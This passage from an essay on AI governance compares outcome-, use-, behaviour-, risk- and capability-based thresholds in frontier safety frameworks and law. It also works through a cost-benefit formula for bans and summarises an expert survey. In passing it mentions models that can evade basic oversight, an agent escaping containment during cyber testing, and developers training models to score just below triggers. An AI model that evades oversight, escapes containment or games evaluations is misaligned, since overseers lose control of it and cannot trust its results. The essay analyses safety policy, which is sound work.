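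The calculation also shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it. Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime baseline could be anywhere from half to five times the true figure. If the extra harm is proportional to the baseline, the threshold for public access could range from 1.7 to 17 percent.

### One model, two cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model instead reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful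 software flaws.

Anterola and colleagues classify Google's threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based. A model that automates break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies would reach OpenAI's High level even if criminals already had tools that worked nearly as well, but it might then add too little harm to cross Google's threshold.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. A model that doubled every ransomware gang's output could cross Google's threshold without automating any of their work. It might also meet OpenAI's definition, in which the word "including" suggests that automation is only an example, but OpenAI would have to choose that broader reading.

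Applying OpenAI's threshold requires testing the model. Google also has to forecast who would attack, what they could do without AI and how much damage would follow. Its staff make this assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and may repeat it for substantially more capable later versions.

In practice, the two companies' methods are more alike than their wording suggests. Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. If a model lacks those capabilities, Google treats the risk as acceptable. This is sound only if Google has foreseen every important route, so its method can miss unlisted harms, as any list can.

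Once a model crosses one of Google's capability thresholds, the company also considers how widely it plans to release the model and whether rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. Google has a lower level for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight, and it may accept the risk from those models if it judges a harmful propensity very unlikely. A capability therefore triggers the review, but the release conditions or the model's propensities can decide the outcome.

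OpenAI applied its own approach when it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases that decision on what the model can do "with the right tools and access", without considering the likely number of attackers. The framework's wording may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

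| Trigger | Example | What somebody has to observe | When | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Damage on the scale in SB 53 | Casualties or losses, and the AI system's contribution | After the disaster | Investigators and courts |
| Use | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A banned practice | Usually after it begins | Regulators |
| Behaviour | Red lines explained on the OECD's website | Proof that the system will never do the forbidden thing | Before release | The developer, with regulators checking |
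| Risk | Koessler and colleagues' proposal | The estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Before major decisions | The developer, ideally against a regulator's limit |
| Capability | OpenAI's High level | Performance on tests | Once there is a model to test | The developer or an outside tester |

Rules can also apply to the developer's procedures. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. One such rule would require developers to isolate agents before testing them on cyberattacks. An inspector could have checked OpenAI's containment in July before any agent escaped.

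### Precise rules that miss their purpose

Hernandez would fix vague bans by prohibiting dangerous precursors. She points to workplace safety, product liability and export controls, where the law can hold companies liable for creating a risky situation even if they meant no harm. She thinks courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary criminal law because mistakes there do not end civilisation. She expects an AGI ban to work more like the EU AI Act, with fines after the fact, so companies could comply with the letter of a vague rule while defeating its purpose. Her model is the nuclear treaties, which she says succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

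The precursors of nuclear weapons are unusually good proxies, however. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium have few other uses, and a group would struggle to obtain either without a government noticing. AI has no comparable ingredient. Large amounts of computing power come closest, but developers also need them for harmless models.

The US federal assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, was meant to reduce deaths in shootings but used a weaker proxy for harm. It identified banned guns by make and model or by a list of features, and it prohibited new magazines holding more than 10 rounds. Anyone could check whether a gun was banned, but many of the listed features had little to do with how deadly it was, and some hunting rifles that stayed legal fired more powerful ammunition. The magazine limit was more closely related to deaths, because people can escape or intervene while a gunman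 reloads. Magazines made before the law stayed legal, just as a ban on new AI models would leave downloaded ones in circulation.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained this pattern in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule picks out a feature that officials can recognise and uses it to stand in for the rule's purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs, for example, to prevent disturbances. The ban is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a noisy customer. Better drafting can reduce such errors, but any rule simple enough to apply will produce some.

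According to Schauer, a rule has force of its own only if officials follow it even in cases where they can see that it does not serve its purpose. If the restaurant's staff may admit any dog that seems quiet, they are judging whether each dog will cause a disturbance, and the ban on dogs is only a rule of thumb. Anthropic used its higher biological threshold as a rule of thumb when it set aside the threshold's literal wording for Claude Opus 4.7.

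A rule that allows no exceptions gives up the best decision in some cases to prevent worse decisions in others. This tradeoff is attractive when the people who would grant exceptions are under pressure to grant too many, as companies competing to release new models are. It is less attractive when the facts change quickly, because the rule's errors grow while everyone remains bound by it. A red line is such a rule, so its supporters have to accept that it will prohibit some harmless cases.

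### When a rough trigger is worth having

How much over-inclusion is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let q be the share of flagged systems that are dangerous, H the harm that a dangerous system would do, r the share of that harm that a ban would avert and B the benefit lost by banning a system. On average, banning a flagged system averts harm worth q × r × H and costs B. A ban is therefore worthwhile if

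q × r × H > B, or equivalently q > B / (r × H)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, a ban would avert half of that harm, and each banned system would have been worth $10 billion. The ban is then worthwhile only if q, the share of banned systems that are dangerous, exceeds 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2 percent. In the invented example of 1,000 systems, 4 of the 104 banned systems are dangerous, or 3.8 percent, so the ban is worthwhile. It averts $2,000 billion in harm and gives up $1,040 billion in benefits. If the test flagged 400 harmless systems instead of 100, the share would be 4 in 404, or about 1 percent. The ban would then not be worthwhile, because it would give up $4,040 billion in benefits to avert the same $2,000 billion in harm.

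A trigger can therefore be wrong about 96 percent of the systems it catches and still do more good than harm. But lawmakers have to apply the rule to each test they add to a list, because a good first test can keep the overall share of dangerous systems above the limit even if the second test is bad. In the earlier example, the second test catches the fifth dangerous system and about 90 more harmless ones. The overall share is still above the limit, at 2.6 percent, but only about 1.1 percent of the newly banned systems are dangerous, so the second test does more harm than good.

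The result depends heavily on H, the size of the catastrophe. If H were $1 billion, the legal threshold, then q, the share of banned systems that are dangerous, would have to exceed 2,000 percent. Even a perfectly accurate ban on systems worth $10 billion each would therefore cost more than it saved. If H were a million billion dollars, q would have to exceed only 0.002 percent. Banning all 1,000 systems without any test would then save more than it cost, since 0.5 percent of them are dangerous. People who expect AI to cause extinction and people who expect only large accidents can accept the same formula and test results and still reach opposite conclusions about a ban.

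Nobody knows q for real AI systems, and r falls close to zero if attackers can switch to an equally capable rival system. If the estimates of q, r and H could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The formula also leaves out how developers may respond to the trigger, for example by training models to score just below it.

It also compares a ban only with doing nothing. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion per system and avert 30 percent of the harm. For the 104 flagged systems, safeguards would produce a net gain of $1,096 billion, compared with $960 billion for the ban. For the 404 systems, safeguards would gain $796 billion, while the ban would lose $2,040 billion. A ban is better when safeguards work badly, a catastrophe would be much larger or the banned systems are worth little.

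Adding everything up in dollars ignores who gains and who loses. The people who miss out on a new medicine are usually not the people a ban protects, and money cannot compensate the dead. A legislature may reasonably give more weight to irreversible harm, but it should say how much more, because that choice can determine whether the ban passes.

### What experts preferred in 2024

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how they would use these triggers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in autumn 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

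| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause | 1.27 |
| If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| If adequate safeguards are impossible, the company should pause | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
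| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents mostly wanted capability thresholds to lead to safeguards, and were much less sure that thresholds should stop development. Support for pausing at a red line was strong partly because the survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds, and accepting that definition almost amounts to accepting a pause.

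Respondents mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), as Koessler and colleagues had proposed. They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), which the researchers attribute mainly to unreliable risk estimates. Respondents also agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

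The survey's respondents answered before the break-ins and suspended releases of 2026, which may have changed some minds about pauses. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Schuett had co-written the proposal for risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because respondents were never explicitly asked whether thresholds were the right tool or which problems they suited.
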